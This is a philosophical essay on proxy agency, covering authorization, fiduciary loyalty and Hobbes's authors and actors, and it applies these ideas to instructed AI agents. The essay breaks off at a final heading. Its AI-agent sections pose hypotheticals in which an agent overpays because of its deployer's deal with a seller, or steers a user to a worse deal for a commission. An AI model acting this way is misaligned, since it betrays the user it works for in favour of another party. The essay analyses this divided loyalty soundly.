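# Acting on another's behalf: philosophical theories of proxy agency and what they say about AI agents

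## What it means for one agent to act for another

Proxy agency is acting through someone else, so that what one person does counts as another's action. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent, here a language model that can operate a web browser, to cancel her newspaper subscription. The program opens the publisher's site, clicks past two discount offers and confirms the cancellation. The publisher stops charging her card and treats her as having cancelled, although she never visited the site.

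The principal is the person for whom another acts, here the woman. The proxy is the one who acts for the principal, and what the proxy does with authority counts as the principal's own act. The third party is whoever the proxy deals with on the principal's behalf, here the publisher. The AI agent occupies the proxy's position in the story, but whether it is a proxy in the full sense or only an instrument, like a telephone, depends on what a proxy has to be. Philosophers and jurists have disagreed about that since Thomas Hobbes took up the question in the seventeenth century.

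In most familiar cases of proxy agency, the proxies are people. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, starts with organizations: when a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation has filed for bankruptcy, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States has entered into it. Individuals use proxies too, as when they give someone a power of attorney to close on a house. Individuals usually do this for convenience, but states and corporations have no other way to act, as Garcia-Godinez points out in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026).

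### Benefit, attribution and responsibility

An act does not become someone's own just because it benefits her or is done out of kindness. If the publisher lost the woman's payment details and stopped billing her, she would be better off, but she would not have cancelled anything. In *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Edlich and Vandieken imagine that Sally drops a pencil and a colleague picks it up, either because he cares about her or because he wants a favour. Sally benefits in both cases, and in the first the colleague acts for her sake. But he acts on her behalf in neither, because that would require exercising a claim, duty or power of hers. Someone can also act on another person's behalf and against her interests. If the publisher had been about to offer its subscribers a free year, cancelling would have been a bad move, but it would still have been the woman's act.

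An act can be attributed to someone, meaning it counts as their own, even if they did not have every detail in mind. Ludwig gives the example of a man who lets an attorney invest his money as she thinks best. The man counts as buying and selling the shares she trades in his name, and he is intentionally handling his investments through her. But he does not intentionally buy those particular shares, which he may never have heard of. Similarly, the woman intentionally cancelled her subscription but did not intentionally turn down the second discount.

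Someone may have to answer for an act that is not their own, as when a dog's owner has to pay for a bite. Lawyers call this vicarious responsibility, and an employer can bear it for an employee's carelessness. Garcia-Godinez distinguishes authorship from ownership: the employee is the author of the careless act, and the employer owns only its consequences. This distinction fits carelessness better than employment in general, because a manager who hires a clerk is also an employee, yet Ludwig counts the hiring as the firm's own act. The same employee may therefore be the firm's proxy when she signs a contract, but not when she spills coffee and the firm has to pay for the damage.

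### Authority and its limits

On nearly every account, authorization makes a proxy's act count as the principal's. Authorization is the act by which a principal gives a proxy the power to act for her, and that power, with its limits, is the proxy's authority. Garcia-Godinez treats authorization as the transfer of a normative capacity, roughly the ability to change rights and duties by an act meant to change them, such as ending a contract. Permission alone does not transfer this capacity; for example, permitting a neighbour to walk through my garden does not enable him to sell it.

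People cannot transfer a capacity they lack. Someone who does not own a house cannot authorize an estate agent to sell it. Garcia-Godinez similarly denies that a man who orders a killing has killed by proxy, since the man had no power to authorize a crime. The norms that settle who can authorize whom, and for what, can come from the law, the rules of a game or a shared social practice.

Lawyers have developed the most detailed account of acting for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows her assent to another, the agent, acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. The agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wishes him to act as he does.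 This authority is express when she has told him what to do and implied when it covers steps she did not mention.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl 2026) illustrates implied authority with an errand. At three in the afternoon, a manager hands her assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She tells him it is urgent but gives no other directions. The assistant could send it by the US Postal Service for $75 or by UPS for $100, but he chooses FedEx at $150. He had authority to spend that much if a reasonable person in his place, knowing what he knew, could have believed he did. Given the urgency and the lack of directions, he probably had that authority. In an earlier version of the case, in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai 2025), the principal sets a limit of $100. An agent who then spends $150 has exceeded his authority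 and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

Implied authority can reach quite far. Desai and Riedl cite a case of 1999, *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, in which a firm had authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. The court held that this included authority to sort out their housing and transport. The woman's instruction raises the same sort of question on a small scale. "Cancel my subscription" expressly covers the cancellation and presumably covers refusing a discount. It is much less clear that it covers agreeing to a $40 termination fee, or deleting the articles she had saved. (Where a principal has only led the third party to believe that someone has authority, lawyers speak of apparent authority.)

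A principal may also give a proxy the power to appoint further proxies. In Garcia-Godinez's example, a trade union authorizes its steward to appoint a consulting company, which then conducts surveys for the union. So whether a proxy's proxy also acts for the principal depends on the terms of the first authorization, and a limited power of attorney can rule out further proxies.

### Four meanings of "agent"

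Much confusion about AI agents comes from the word "agent". In philosophy, an agent is one who acts for reasons. Garcia-Godinez follows the American philosopher of action Donald Davidson, who held that a bodily movement is an intentional action only under a description that connects it with what the agent believes and wants. Others require less and let agency come in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities that a system may have to a greater or lesser extent: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. By that measure, a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place on the reef to settle, is a modest kind of agent, and so is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room.

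In law, an agent is someone who can bind a principal, which means that his actions within his authority change her legal relations with other people. Economists use the word for anyone a principal engages to do something for her, and they study what happens when the two want different things. In computing, an agent is a program that pursues tasks. Desai and Riedl rely on the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows.

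Someone or something can be an agent in one of these senses but not in another. A gardener acts for reasons and works for pay, but cannot sign a contract for the household. A niece who holds her uncle's power of attorney can sign for him although nobody hired her. A robot vacuum is an agent in the computing sense, but it cannot make legal commitments for anyone.

Legal scholars now debate the shift from one meaning of "agent" to another. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, urged in 2024 that people take the word seriously in its legal and social sense when they apply it to software. Desai and Riedl object that an agent in computing is a tool that extends what its user can do, while an agent in law extends the principal's legal personality. They are surely right that calling software an agent does not make it one in the legal sense. But a tool that chooses its own route to a goal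 and deals with strangers along the way does some of the work for which people have long used legal agents, so calling it a tool does not settle the question.

### The instructed AI agent at the end of 2026

There is still no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's governance framework of January 2026, which Raji and Bashir (2026) discuss in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, acknowledges this and instead describes features that such systems share. They plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national statutes written by the United Nations' commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), covers automated systems that can act without a person's review or intervention, but does not use the word "agent". It has one article on the attribution of these systems' actions and a separate one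 on unexpected actions.

Most of these systems are language models that work in a loop. The model receives a task in words and some information about its surroundings, chooses an action such as a search or a click, receives the result, and chooses again. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent booking a holiday, which may browse for recommendations, query flight databases and exchange messages with an airline's own agent. Some products split the work among several agents. In Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in November 2024, an "Orchestrator" assigns work to other agents, which browse, handle files or write code.

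An AI agent is "instructed" when it acts on a particular person's or firm's instructions, but those seldom come from one source. As Riedl and Desai note, the objective may come from the developer, from the user or operator, or from a combination. The developer trains the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, partly on examples of preferred answers and partly by penalizing outputs that a second program, itself often trained on human judgements, rates poorly. This training shapes the model's conduct before any customer uses it. The deploying business, which may be a different company, builds a product on the model, decides which tools it may use and can block particular actions or websites. The user then states the task.

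In the subscription case, the developer's training might keep the model from falsely telling the publisher that the woman has died so that she avoids a fee. The business that deployed the agent might have set it to ask before spending money, and the woman herself gave it a one-sentence instruction.

The layers can also conflict. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken his duty of loyalty to the buyer, but with software, the buyer may never have been the only principal.

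The third party sees little of this. South and colleagues observe that the limits a user sets in a prompt may fail, and that a deployer's restrictions are usually unknown to the website the agent is dealing with. They propose digital credentials that would let the website check that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. These credentials would build on the protocols people already use to let a calendar application read their calendars.

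Desai and Riedl report the clearest recent figures on how independently AI agents work, which come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and its success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76%. Anthropic was measuring its own product as used by its own engineers, so both figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Organizations have nevertheless adopted agents quickly. According to KPMG figures cited by Raji and Bashir, the share that had deployed them rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. In a version of their paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton write that people still set most of the final goals, while the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

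### The conditions that theories propose

Authorization is common ground among Garcia-Godinez, Ludwig and the American Law Institute, at least for ordinary cases. They differ over what has to accompany it. Their requirements, put together, give seven candidates for what makes one agent's act count as another's:

1. The principal has the power in question, and could rightfully do the act herself.
2. She confers that power on the proxy.
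3. The proxy accepts the role.
4. The proxy intends to act for the principal.
5. The act stays within the scope of the authority.
6. The third party can recognize the arrangement.
7. Someone can answer for the act.

Several of these are open to dispute even when everyone involved is human. Parents sign for small children who have given them no authority to do so. Edlich and Vandieken count parents among those who act on another's behalf, but Garcia-Godinez requires agreement and would have to call this a different relationship. Ludwig holds that a spokesperson's words count as the group's announcement only if the audience can recognize her role. Contract law is less strict, since, as Desai and Riedl explain, a principal can be party to a contract even if the seller did not know she existed, though the agent is then also liable on it.

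The seventh candidate, responsibility, looks more like a consequence of acting by proxy than a condition of it, because Garcia-Godinez derives it from participation in the act. But there is a practical reason to keep it on the list. Desai and Riedl argue that third parties could never rely on agents if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones.

Garcia-Godinez deliberately leaves loyalty off the list, although the American Law Institute defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent holds power over another's affairs and owes that person loyalty. On his account, a proxy must follow the authorization, whether or not this is good for the principal. An estate agent who sells a house at a poor price but within his instructions has still sold it for its owner.

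## A lawyer settles a claim in her client's name, on his behalf and for his sake

A collector pays $90,000 for a painting that arrives with a torn canvas. He claims $30,000 from the gallery and authorizes his lawyer to settle for whatever she thinks reasonable. She likes him and knows that he dreads a trial. She gets him $24,000 and signs the agreement with his name, followed by her own as his attorney. She has acted in his name, on his behalf and for his sake.

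Small changes to the story show that these three relations are distinct. Suppose the collector values his privacy, so the lawyer bought the painting and now settles the claim as if for herself, and the gallery never hears of him. She acts on his behalf but not in his name, although the law on hidden principals can still treat the settlement as his. Or suppose she names him but gives in too early, accepting $8,000 when the gallery would have paid three times that. She had authority, so he has settled, against his own interest. In another version, she wins him $29,000 because the art press is following the dispute and she wants to look brilliant. He benefits, but she has not acted for his sake.

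A friend of the collector may care about him more than the lawyer does. The friend takes the gallery's owner to dinner and hints that generosity would be good for business. He is acting for the collector's sake and, if the hint works, in the collector's interest, but he cannot settle the claim because he has no authority to do so.

As in the dropped-pencil example from Edlich and Vandieken, acting for someone's sake depends on motive, and acting in his interest depends on whether he benefits. Acting on his behalf depends on standing, which is the position to do something that counts, such as demanding a refund or giving up the right to one. The lawyer gets her standing from the collector, regardless of how she feels about him or how badly she bargains. The contract is not void merely because everyone later agrees that she should never have signed it.

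### Standing that comes from someone else

Edlich and Vandieken call an action "normatively other-directed" when the person acts on claims, duties or powers that derive from someone else's, and doing so is part of what makes the action what it is. The settlement meets both conditions, since the lawyer could not settle a claim that nobody had. The friend's hint meets neither, because he could have made it even if the painting had arrived in perfect condition.

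Suppose the friend stops hinting and tells the owner, "You sold him a torn painting and you owe him a refund." He is pressing the collector's claim, and on Edlich and Vandieken's view he is acting on the collector's behalf, although nobody authorized him. They call this normative support. In one of their examples, students catch a man stealing a classmate's laptop while she is out of the room. They can demand that he apologize to her, but they cannot accept the apology for her. In another, a man on the metro makes a racist remark to a woman who would rather let it pass, and a fellow passenger confronts him anyway. The passenger speaks on her behalf, though probably against her wishes.

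A supporter needs only the standing that members of a moral community ordinarily have to concern themselves with one another's claims, and he can lose it through hypocrisy or complicity. A representative needs more because she takes up the other person's position. The norms of the setting must make that legitimate, which usually requires authorization. Only the representative is a proxy in the sense that matters for attributing her acts to the other person. If the friend insults the gallery's owner while supporting the collector, the insult is not attributed to the collector.

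According to Edlich and Vandieken, the lawyer, unlike the friend, "normatively replace[s]" the collector. Some of his claims, duties and powers in a certain domain pass to her, so that for the time being she can act on them and he cannot. He remains their primary bearer, and her standing is derivative. From this they draw the strong conclusion that while a lawyer has authority to negotiate for her client, he cannot negotiate directly, and he gets his position back only by withdrawing her authority.

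That seems too strong for most lawyers and clients. In the United States, professional rules generally keep the gallery's lawyer from approaching the collector without his lawyer's consent, but they do not stop the collector and the gallery's owner from settling the matter directly. A person who gives someone a power of attorney to sell his house can normally still sell it himself. Edlich and Vandieken concede in a note that replacement comes in degrees and that a client may keep important powers. They could also answer that a client who settles directly has thereby withdrawn his lawyer's authority. But then the claim that he cannot act for himself would rule out very little, since he could end the lawyer's authority simply by settling.

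The lawyer and the friend still differ if we drop the strong thesis. Once the lawyer settles the collector's claim, he has nothing left to settle, but he keeps his claim however often the friend demands a refund. A representative is therefore someone whose act changes the principal's position as his own act would, whether or not he could have acted first.

A rival account makes acting on someone's behalf depend on the agent's state of mind. Neil Roughley's *On Behalfness*, as summarized by SciPod, a site that popularizes research, holds that a person acts on another's behalf when she adopts one of his goals because she believes it is his, and then acts for reasons that the goal supplies. If he needs medicine, the fact that the pharmacy is about to close becomes a reason for her to hurry. This account captures what it is to take someone's side, but it explains less well why a contract binds.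 A lawyer who has stopped thinking about the collector's goals, and signs whatever the gallery sends so that she can catch a train, has still settled his claim if she had the authority.

### Acting in his name

In the first version of the story, the lawyer acts in the collector's name simply by telling the gallery whose claim she is settling. The legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel require more than disclosure. *The Case Against Privatization* (2012) argues that private bodies cannot carry out certain decisions of the state at all, and its main examples are private prisons and mercenaries. Suppose a private warder locks a prisoner up for exactly as long as the court ordered, in a cell as good as any public one. In their view, he has conformed to the state's order but has not executed it, and nobody can attribute what he did to the state. Since the point of punishment is for the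 state to condemn the crime, confinement that is not the state's act fails to achieve it.

The missing element is deference. To act in the state's name, an official has to put the state's judgement about what the public interest requires in place of his own. A contractor who does what he sincerely thinks best for the public may get good results, even better ones, but he is carrying out his own judgement. The lawyer can fail to defer to the collector in the same way. Suppose he has told her that he wants a public admission from the gallery more than money. She thinks this is foolish and settles for $29,000 with no admission. She may well have served him better than he would have served himself, but she has put her judgement in place of his while signing his name.

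Most academic criticism of privatization would lose its force if private prisons turned out to be cheaper and kinder. Volokh (2026) observes in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* that much of it is conventional policy analysis. Dorfman and Harel's objection would stand regardless of the results. *Against Privatization as Such* (2015) adds another objection, that handing services to private firms erodes citizens' shared responsibility for them, however well the firms perform.

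One reply is that public prisons also depend on private individuals. A warder employed by the state took the job under a contract, perhaps for the pension, and may despise the policies he enforces, while a security firm's employee may follow the same policies scrupulously. If deference is an attitude, either of them can have it. Dorfman and Harel can answer that deference also depends on how the work is organized, since politicians can redirect an official during the work, whereas a contractor owes only what the contract specifies. But private arrangements can allow for redirection too. DeMott (2021), in *The Domains of Loyalty*, notes that under the law of agency a principal can give new instructions during the work and dismiss the agent at any time, even if doing so breaks their contract. The collector can therefore correct his lawyer, who is in private practice, as readily as a minister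 can correct many officials.

So Dorfman and Harel seem right that acting in someone's name, in the fuller sense, takes deference, but wrong if they think that only an official can defer. Punishment may still be an exception, because a community may need its own officers to condemn a crime in public. That reason does not apply to a torn painting. Deference also does not require constant supervision. As DeMott notes, a principal who tried to control an agent at every moment would defeat the purpose of having one.

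### Acting for his sake

Lawyers, trustees and company directors owe loyalty to the people whose affairs they manage. Does that loyalty require a fiduciary to act for the other person's sake, or only to behave as if they were doing so?

*Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (Galoob and Leib 2018) begins with an English case about a director's motive for giving good advice. Fassihi was a director of Item Software, a small distributor that mainly sold the products of a company called Isograph. In November 1998 Item's managing director decided to renegotiate its terms with Isograph, and Fassihi urged him to drive a hard bargain, which was plausibly in Item's interest. But Fassihi had secretly proposed setting up his own company to market Isograph's products, and he was also urging Isograph to drop Item. The talks failed, and Isograph ended the contract. Item claimed that Fassihi had given the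 advice to wreck the talks and take the business.

Stephen Smith argues in *The Deed Not the Motive* that motive should not matter in law. He thinks courts should ask whether a fiduciary has fulfilled her mandate, such as running the trust or providing the legal services, and not whether she did it loyally. This view belongs to an old tradition that includes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom DeMott quotes as writing that "a man may have as bad a heart as he chooses" so long as his conduct is within the rules.

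Lionel Smith answers his namesake in *The Cough Drops on Loyalty* (2024) by looking at what courts order. Besides ordering people to pay money, they set aside the exercise of a power when its holder used it for a purpose other than the one for which she received it. The complaint in such a case is about her purpose rather than the quality of her decision, so the court has to ask what was in her mind. In *Can We Be Obliged to Be Selfless?* (2013) he had already argued that loyalty is a requirement on how a fiduciary uses her discretion, and not strictly a duty owed to someone.

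If the lawyer accepted the $8,000 settlement out of carelessness, the collector may have a complaint against her, but the settlement can't be challenged on grounds of loyalty. If she accepted it to please the gallery's owner, whose business she hoped to get, then on Lionel Smith's view a court could set it aside retroactively. So although Edlich and Vandieken exclude motive from their account of acting on someone's behalf, it can still be a reason for a court to undo what the proxy did. A proper purpose doesn't require affection, however. The vain lawyer who fought for $29,000 would probably pass, because she used her power to get her client a good settlement.

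Galoob and Leib also take an intermediate position. They hold that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates and how her deliberation connects to her actions. In DeMott's account of their later paper, *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, an action is disloyal if its motives are incompatible with "robustly" giving the other person's interests "non-derivative significance". The fiduciary must give weight to that person's interests because they are his, and must continue to do so when circumstances change. She can do this while also wanting a fee or a good reputation, but not while wanting to sabotage him.

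DeMott finds this attractive but objects that the law tolerates some conduct that a principal would call betrayal. An agent may plan and prepare, without telling her principal, to compete with him after she leaves. She breaches her duty only if she uses improper means, such as exploiting his confidential information. DeMott therefore prefers to say that fiduciaries must act "as if" they were trustworthy and free of conflicts, whatever their motives.

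Paul Miller likewise describes loyalty in terms of standards of conduct. In *The Morality of Fiduciary Law* (2021), he distinguishes fiduciaries who must avoid every unauthorized conflict from those whom courts judge by how their work affects the beneficiary's interests. A further group, who have an authorized stake of their own, must maintain solidarity with the others involved. Miller justifies fiduciary duties by the form of the relationship, in which one person holds power that exists for another's benefit. A review of his work on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new research, explains that any gains from using the power therefore belong to the beneficiary. If the lawyer took a secret commission from the gallery, she would have to hand it over even if she cared deeply about her client. In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* (2013), Miller remarks that people who claim loyalty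 requires altruism usually don't elaborate much.

D. Gordon Smith and Gracheva (2024), in *Is Fiduciary Loyalty Really Loyalty?*, compared about 134,500 American judicial opinions with news, magazines and blogs, and concluded that what judges mean by fiduciary loyalty is largely distinct from ordinary loyalty. But they found that judges tend to describe how sincere and thorough a fiduciary's commitment is. Sincerity seems to concern motive, so the study does not settle the dispute in favour of conduct.

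The evidence on behaviour comes from a study of annuity sales between 2013 and 2015 by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, which DeMott describes. They compared brokers in neighbouring counties on either side of state borders where the law differed. Brokers who owed their customers a fiduciary duty sold products with risk-adjusted returns a quarter of a percentage point higher. The researchers could show that these customers were better off without knowing whether the brokers cared about them.

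Samet's *Fiduciary Loyalty as Kantian Virtue* allows for two senses of loyalty. In the thin sense, loyalty means acting only in the principal's best interests, which the state can legitimately enforce. In the thick sense, it is an attitude in which selfless action comes easily and exploiting the other person's weakness is unthinkable. Acting for someone's sake, as Edlich and Vandieken use the phrase, is much closer to thick loyalty, and a lawyer can be perfectly good without acting for her client's sake.

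### An AI agent and a disputed bill

Suppose a woman disputes a $640 electricity bill and tells an AI agent to settle it for no more than $400. The agent writes to the supplier, explains that it is an AI system acting for the account holder, cites her meter readings and agrees on $380. Of the three relations, only acting for her sake requires the agent to have a mind that cares about her.

To act on her behalf, the agent needs standing, which would have to come from her right to a correct bill and her power to compromise over it. Whether software can receive such a power depends on the norms in force. Edlich and Vandieken mention societies in which husbands could sign contracts for their wives without asking them. On one reading, this practice gave the husbands standing even though it was unjust. By the same reasoning, law or custom could give or refuse standing to software. If they refuse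 it, the woman may still have settled her bill by using the program, much as she might use a letter, but nobody has acted on her behalf.

The agent acts in her name, in the simple sense, by saying whom it is writing for. Deference is harder to establish. If the agent calculates that paying $450 today would spare her later trouble, but keeps to her $400 limit anyway or asks her, it does what a deferential lawyer would do. If it stays below $400 only because a lower figure scores better by its own measure, it merely conforms to her instruction. The $380 settlement looks the same in both cases, but testers could change the limit and see whether the agent's offers follow. Even an agent that passed might not be deferring in Dorfman and Harel's sense, if that requires understanding the limit as someone else's judgement.

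A similar test bears on Galoob and Leib's requirement. We could tell the agent that she is moving house and wants the account closed quickly, then see whether it gives up some money for speed. If it does, her interests affect its choices in a way that adjusts to her circumstances. But her interests would still have only derivative weight if the agent favoured her only as long as this suited the company that deployed it. This divided loyalty matters more when bargaining is the agent's regular work. Passing every such test would not show that the agent cares about her, just as the annuity sales did not show that the brokers cared.

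The woman may not need the AI agent to care about her. DeMott's "as if" standard lets even a suspicious client hire a lawyer, because the law holds the lawyer to it. That assurance depends on there being someone the law can hold responsible. A court can make a lawyer hand over a secret commission, but if the AI agent steered the woman towards a worse deal in return for a commission from the supplier, she would have to pursue the company that received the money.

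## Hobbes's bridge, hospital and state: authors, actors and artificial persons

A woman whose AI agent steers her towards a bad deal needs someone to hold responsible. Thomas Hobbes built his theory of representation around that need. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that an act belongs to whoever is responsible for it, even if someone else performed it, and he based his theory of the state on this idea.

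Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, traces the idea to Roman commercial law, under which the owner of a ship or shop could appoint a captain or manager and was then bound by what that person did. Hobbes took his vocabulary from the theatre, where *persona* had meant an actor's mask.

### The actor and the author

Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions people consider either as his own or as representing those of another man or thing. He calls someone who speaks for himself a natural person and someone who speaks for another an artificial person. "Artificial" describes the role and has nothing to do with machinery, so the same lawyer is a natural person when she orders lunch and an artificial person when she settles her client's claim.

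Hobbes calls a representative who has permission to act an "actor", and the one who owns the actor's words and deeds the "author". The author is therefore the principal, and the actor is the proxy. Hobbes means ownership literally. Just as a man who owns a horse has dominion over it, a man can have a right to do an act, and Hobbes calls this right "authority". If the horse's owner licenses a servant to sell it, the servant sells it by the owner's right, and the sale is the owner's.

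The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to this way of talking. He said that when a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, the servant acts for the master, but the master himself does not act. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the master must own the consequences as if he had paid the stranger himself. That seems right. If the stranger later demanded the money again, it would be odd to say that the master had never paid.

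Skinner also raises a small puzzle about a servant whose master orders him to walk to a neighbour's house with a message, but who decides to run. Going to the house is apparently his master's act, but running is his own. An AI agent that chooses its own route to a goal raises the same puzzle at almost every step.

On Skinner's reading, the author takes on a duty to own what the actor does and a duty not to interfere, because he has handed over his right. But Hobbes describes the actor's licence as coming from the person "whose right it is", which suggests that the author still has the right while the actor uses it. Edlich and Vandieken's similar claim, that a client cannot negotiate while his lawyer does so, faces a similar difficulty.

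### Agreements made through an actor

Suppose a wool merchant commissions a buyer to spend up to £50 at a fair. If the buyer agrees to pay £40, then by Hobbes's rules the agreement binds the merchant as fully as if he had made it himself, and does not bind the buyer. If the buyer agrees to pay £70, the merchant owes nothing, because an agreement obliges only its author. A seller who does not check the buyer's limit deals with him "at his own peril".

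If a swindler who has never met the merchant claims to be his buyer and makes an agreement, it binds the swindler alone, "there being no author but himself".

The seller can protect himself by asking the buyer for proof of his commission. If the seller means to deal with the merchant and the buyer cannot provide it, the seller may withdraw, because he has made the merchant a promise and received no assurance in return. But if the seller knew from the start that he would get only the buyer's word, the agreement is binding, and the buyer has made himself its author.

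These rules leave at least one case unclear. A buyer who honestly misremembers his limit and agrees to £70 has not bound the merchant, but he has not pretended to anything either. If the seller was relying on the buyer's word alone, Hobbes can treat the buyer as the author. If the seller had seen an out-of-date letter of commission that gave a higher limit, it is hard to find anyone in Hobbes's scheme who owes him the £70. (Modern law would often help him through the doctrine of apparent authority.)

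Hobbes has a separate rule for wrongdoing. If an author commands something against the law of nature, and the actor has already covenanted to obey him, the author breaks that law and the actor does not. Hobbes later limits this excuse. In a passage from chapter 27, reproduced in Pomona College's seminar handout *Authorization* (2013), he says that the author cannot accuse the actor, who was only his instrument, but that both are criminals towards an injured third person.

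### Bridges, children and heathen gods

An actor can also represent something that cannot authorize him. Hobbes's examples are a church, a hospital and a bridge, which a rector, a master or an overseer may represent. The owner of a bridge can authorize an overseer to pay for its repair, and the overseer then acts for the bridge. Because this arrangement depends on someone's right to own or govern the thing, Hobbes thinks nobody could represent a bridge before there was a government.

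He treats children and the mad similarly. A guardian can act for them, but they cannot author his actions unless they gain the use of reason and judge those actions reasonable. Until then, the guardian's authority comes from whoever has the right to govern them. Hobbes can therefore easily explain how parents sign for small children without the child's agreement, a case that is a problem for Garcia-Godinez's theory.

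The gods of the heathen could even own land through their priests. Hobbes thought such a god was "nothing", but its priests could still act for it because the state had given them authority.

Skinner explains that in all these cases, whoever authorizes the representative must have some kind of dominion over the thing or person represented. He may own it, as with the bridge, or govern it, as with the hospital and the child. The state had dominion over the heathen gods. Hobbes also recognizes dominion that comes from bringing someone into the world, which a mother has over her infant where there is no government. Skinner uses this kind of dominion to explain who can authorize the acts of a state.

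### How a multitude becomes one person

Hobbes holds that a multitude becomes one person when one man or one assembly represents it, with the consent of every member. The multitude is one because of "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". It therefore cannot appoint a representative as a single body, because it is not a single body until it is represented. Unlike some modern theorists of group agency, Hobbes does not attribute to the group a mind of its own.

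Suppose 300 shipwrecked passengers want to stop fighting over the supplies. Each tells each of the others that he will give the ship's carpenter his right to govern himself, and authorize whatever she does, if the other does the same. The passengers are now 300 authors, and the carpenter is their one actor. She has promised nothing. She could not have promised the passengers anything as a body, because they were not yet a body when they chose her.

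Hobbes was responding to Henry Parker, who wrote for Parliament against the king in 1642. According to Skinner, Parker argued that the people as a whole had set up the monarchy and remained superior to it. Hobbes replied that the people do not exist as a whole apart from their representative. He drew the harsh conclusion that a subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice is complaining about an act of which he is himself the author, and that a rebel whom the sovereign punishes is the author of his own punishment.

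If the representative is an assembly, the majority speaks for everyone. Hobbes treats this as subtraction. If five members vote against a proposal and four vote for it, four votes on each side cancel out, leaving one negative vote uncontradicted. An evenly divided assembly is usually "mute", but in a trial a tie acquits the defendant, because failing to condemn someone absolves them.

### What kind of person is the state?

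The sovereign acts, but the laws and debts are supposed to belong to the state. Skinner argues that the state is a "purely artificial person", which others can represent but which cannot authorize anyone. (He applies "artificial" to the one represented, as Hobbes later did in *De Homine* of 1658.) The state's authority comes from the members of the multitude, who created it by uniting, much as a mother brings a child into the world.

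Skinner likens the state to Hobbes's bridge rather than to a character in a play. On his view, when an overseer with proper authority pays a mason, the bridge has truly paid him, and when the sovereign makes a law, the state has truly made it. When an actor plays Agamemnon, by contrast, the audience attributes his words to Agamemnon only "by fiction".

David Runciman disagreed in *What Kind of Person Is Hobbes's State?* (2000), arguing that the state is a person by fiction. Brito Vieira defends this reading in *Making Up and Making Real*. On this reading, attribution is true when the one represented can authorize the actor and own his acts, and fictional when the one represented can do neither. Neither a bridge nor a state can do these things, so both are persons by fiction. The English text favours this reading, since Hobbes gives the church, the hospital and the bridge as examples of things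 "represented by fiction". Skinner had to call that phrase misleading, and he pointed out that Hobbes dropped it from the Latin edition of 1668. Brito Vieira reports that Skinner has since adopted Runciman's view.

The word "fiction" can mislead, because a fictional person can have real effects. A company, for example, has no body, but it can own a warehouse and lose it to creditors. Brito Vieira recalls a medieval dispute over corporations in which William of Ockham objected that a fictitious person exists only in the mind, and the jurist Bartolus answered that it exists within the law.

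Both readings face the same difficulty, however. Bridges and hospitals can have representatives only where there is already a government, and the state is supposed to create the government. Brito Vieira answers that Hobbes doesn't base the state on civil law, because even before civil law exists, people can represent themselves and natural law requires them to seek peace and keep their covenants.

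One could also argue that the sovereign represents only the subjects. Hobbes sometimes calls him the representative of them all, and Orwin (1975), in *On the Sovereign Authorization*, observes that authorization is the only kind of representation Hobbes uses in his political theory. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, rejects both Skinner's account and Runciman's because a commonwealth also includes the flesh-and-blood multitude. This is a fair point, because Hobbes's sovereign needs his subjects' strength and money, and the state's personality, whatever kind it is, cannot fight or pay taxes.

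### Pitkin's objection

Pitkin (1964) calls Hobbes's account of representation "temptingly plausible" and "peculiarly wrong". Her main complaint is that it is one-sided, because the representative gets the right to act while the people he represents get the obligations and the blame.

Hobbes cannot answer this objection by pointing to limits on the actor's authority, because a limit does not impose a duty to the people represented. *Hanna Pitkin on Hobbes and the concept of representation* (2013), a blog summary of Pitkin's later book, explains that a Hobbesian representative who oversteps his authority stops representing people rather than representing them badly. The sovereign cannot overstep his authority, because it has no limits. Hobbes does say that the sovereign must look after the people's safety, but the sovereign is accountable for this only to God.

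Skinner emphasizes that sovereigns hold an office with duties and do not own their power. This makes Hobbes's sovereign sound less like a tyrant, but it does not answer Pitkin's objection, because the sovereign still does not owe those duties to the subjects.

A better reply starts from Hobbes's rule about wrongdoing, which mentions an actor "obliged by former covenant" to obey his author. An actor can therefore owe his author something under a separate agreement. Suppose the wool merchant's buyer has promised to look for the best price but pays his cousin £45 for wool worth £30. The purchase is still the merchant's, and he owes the £45, because the buyer had authority to spend it. But the merchant can also complain that the buyer broke his promise. The sovereign owes his subjects nothing because he made no covenant with them, which is a feature of Hobbes's politics rather than of authorization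 in general.

This reply works for wool buyers but not for kings, because most citizens never make a separate agreement with the people who govern them. If a representative's duties have to come from such agreements, representatives owe most citizens nothing, and Pitkin is right to find that a strange account of political representation.

### States, corporations and AI

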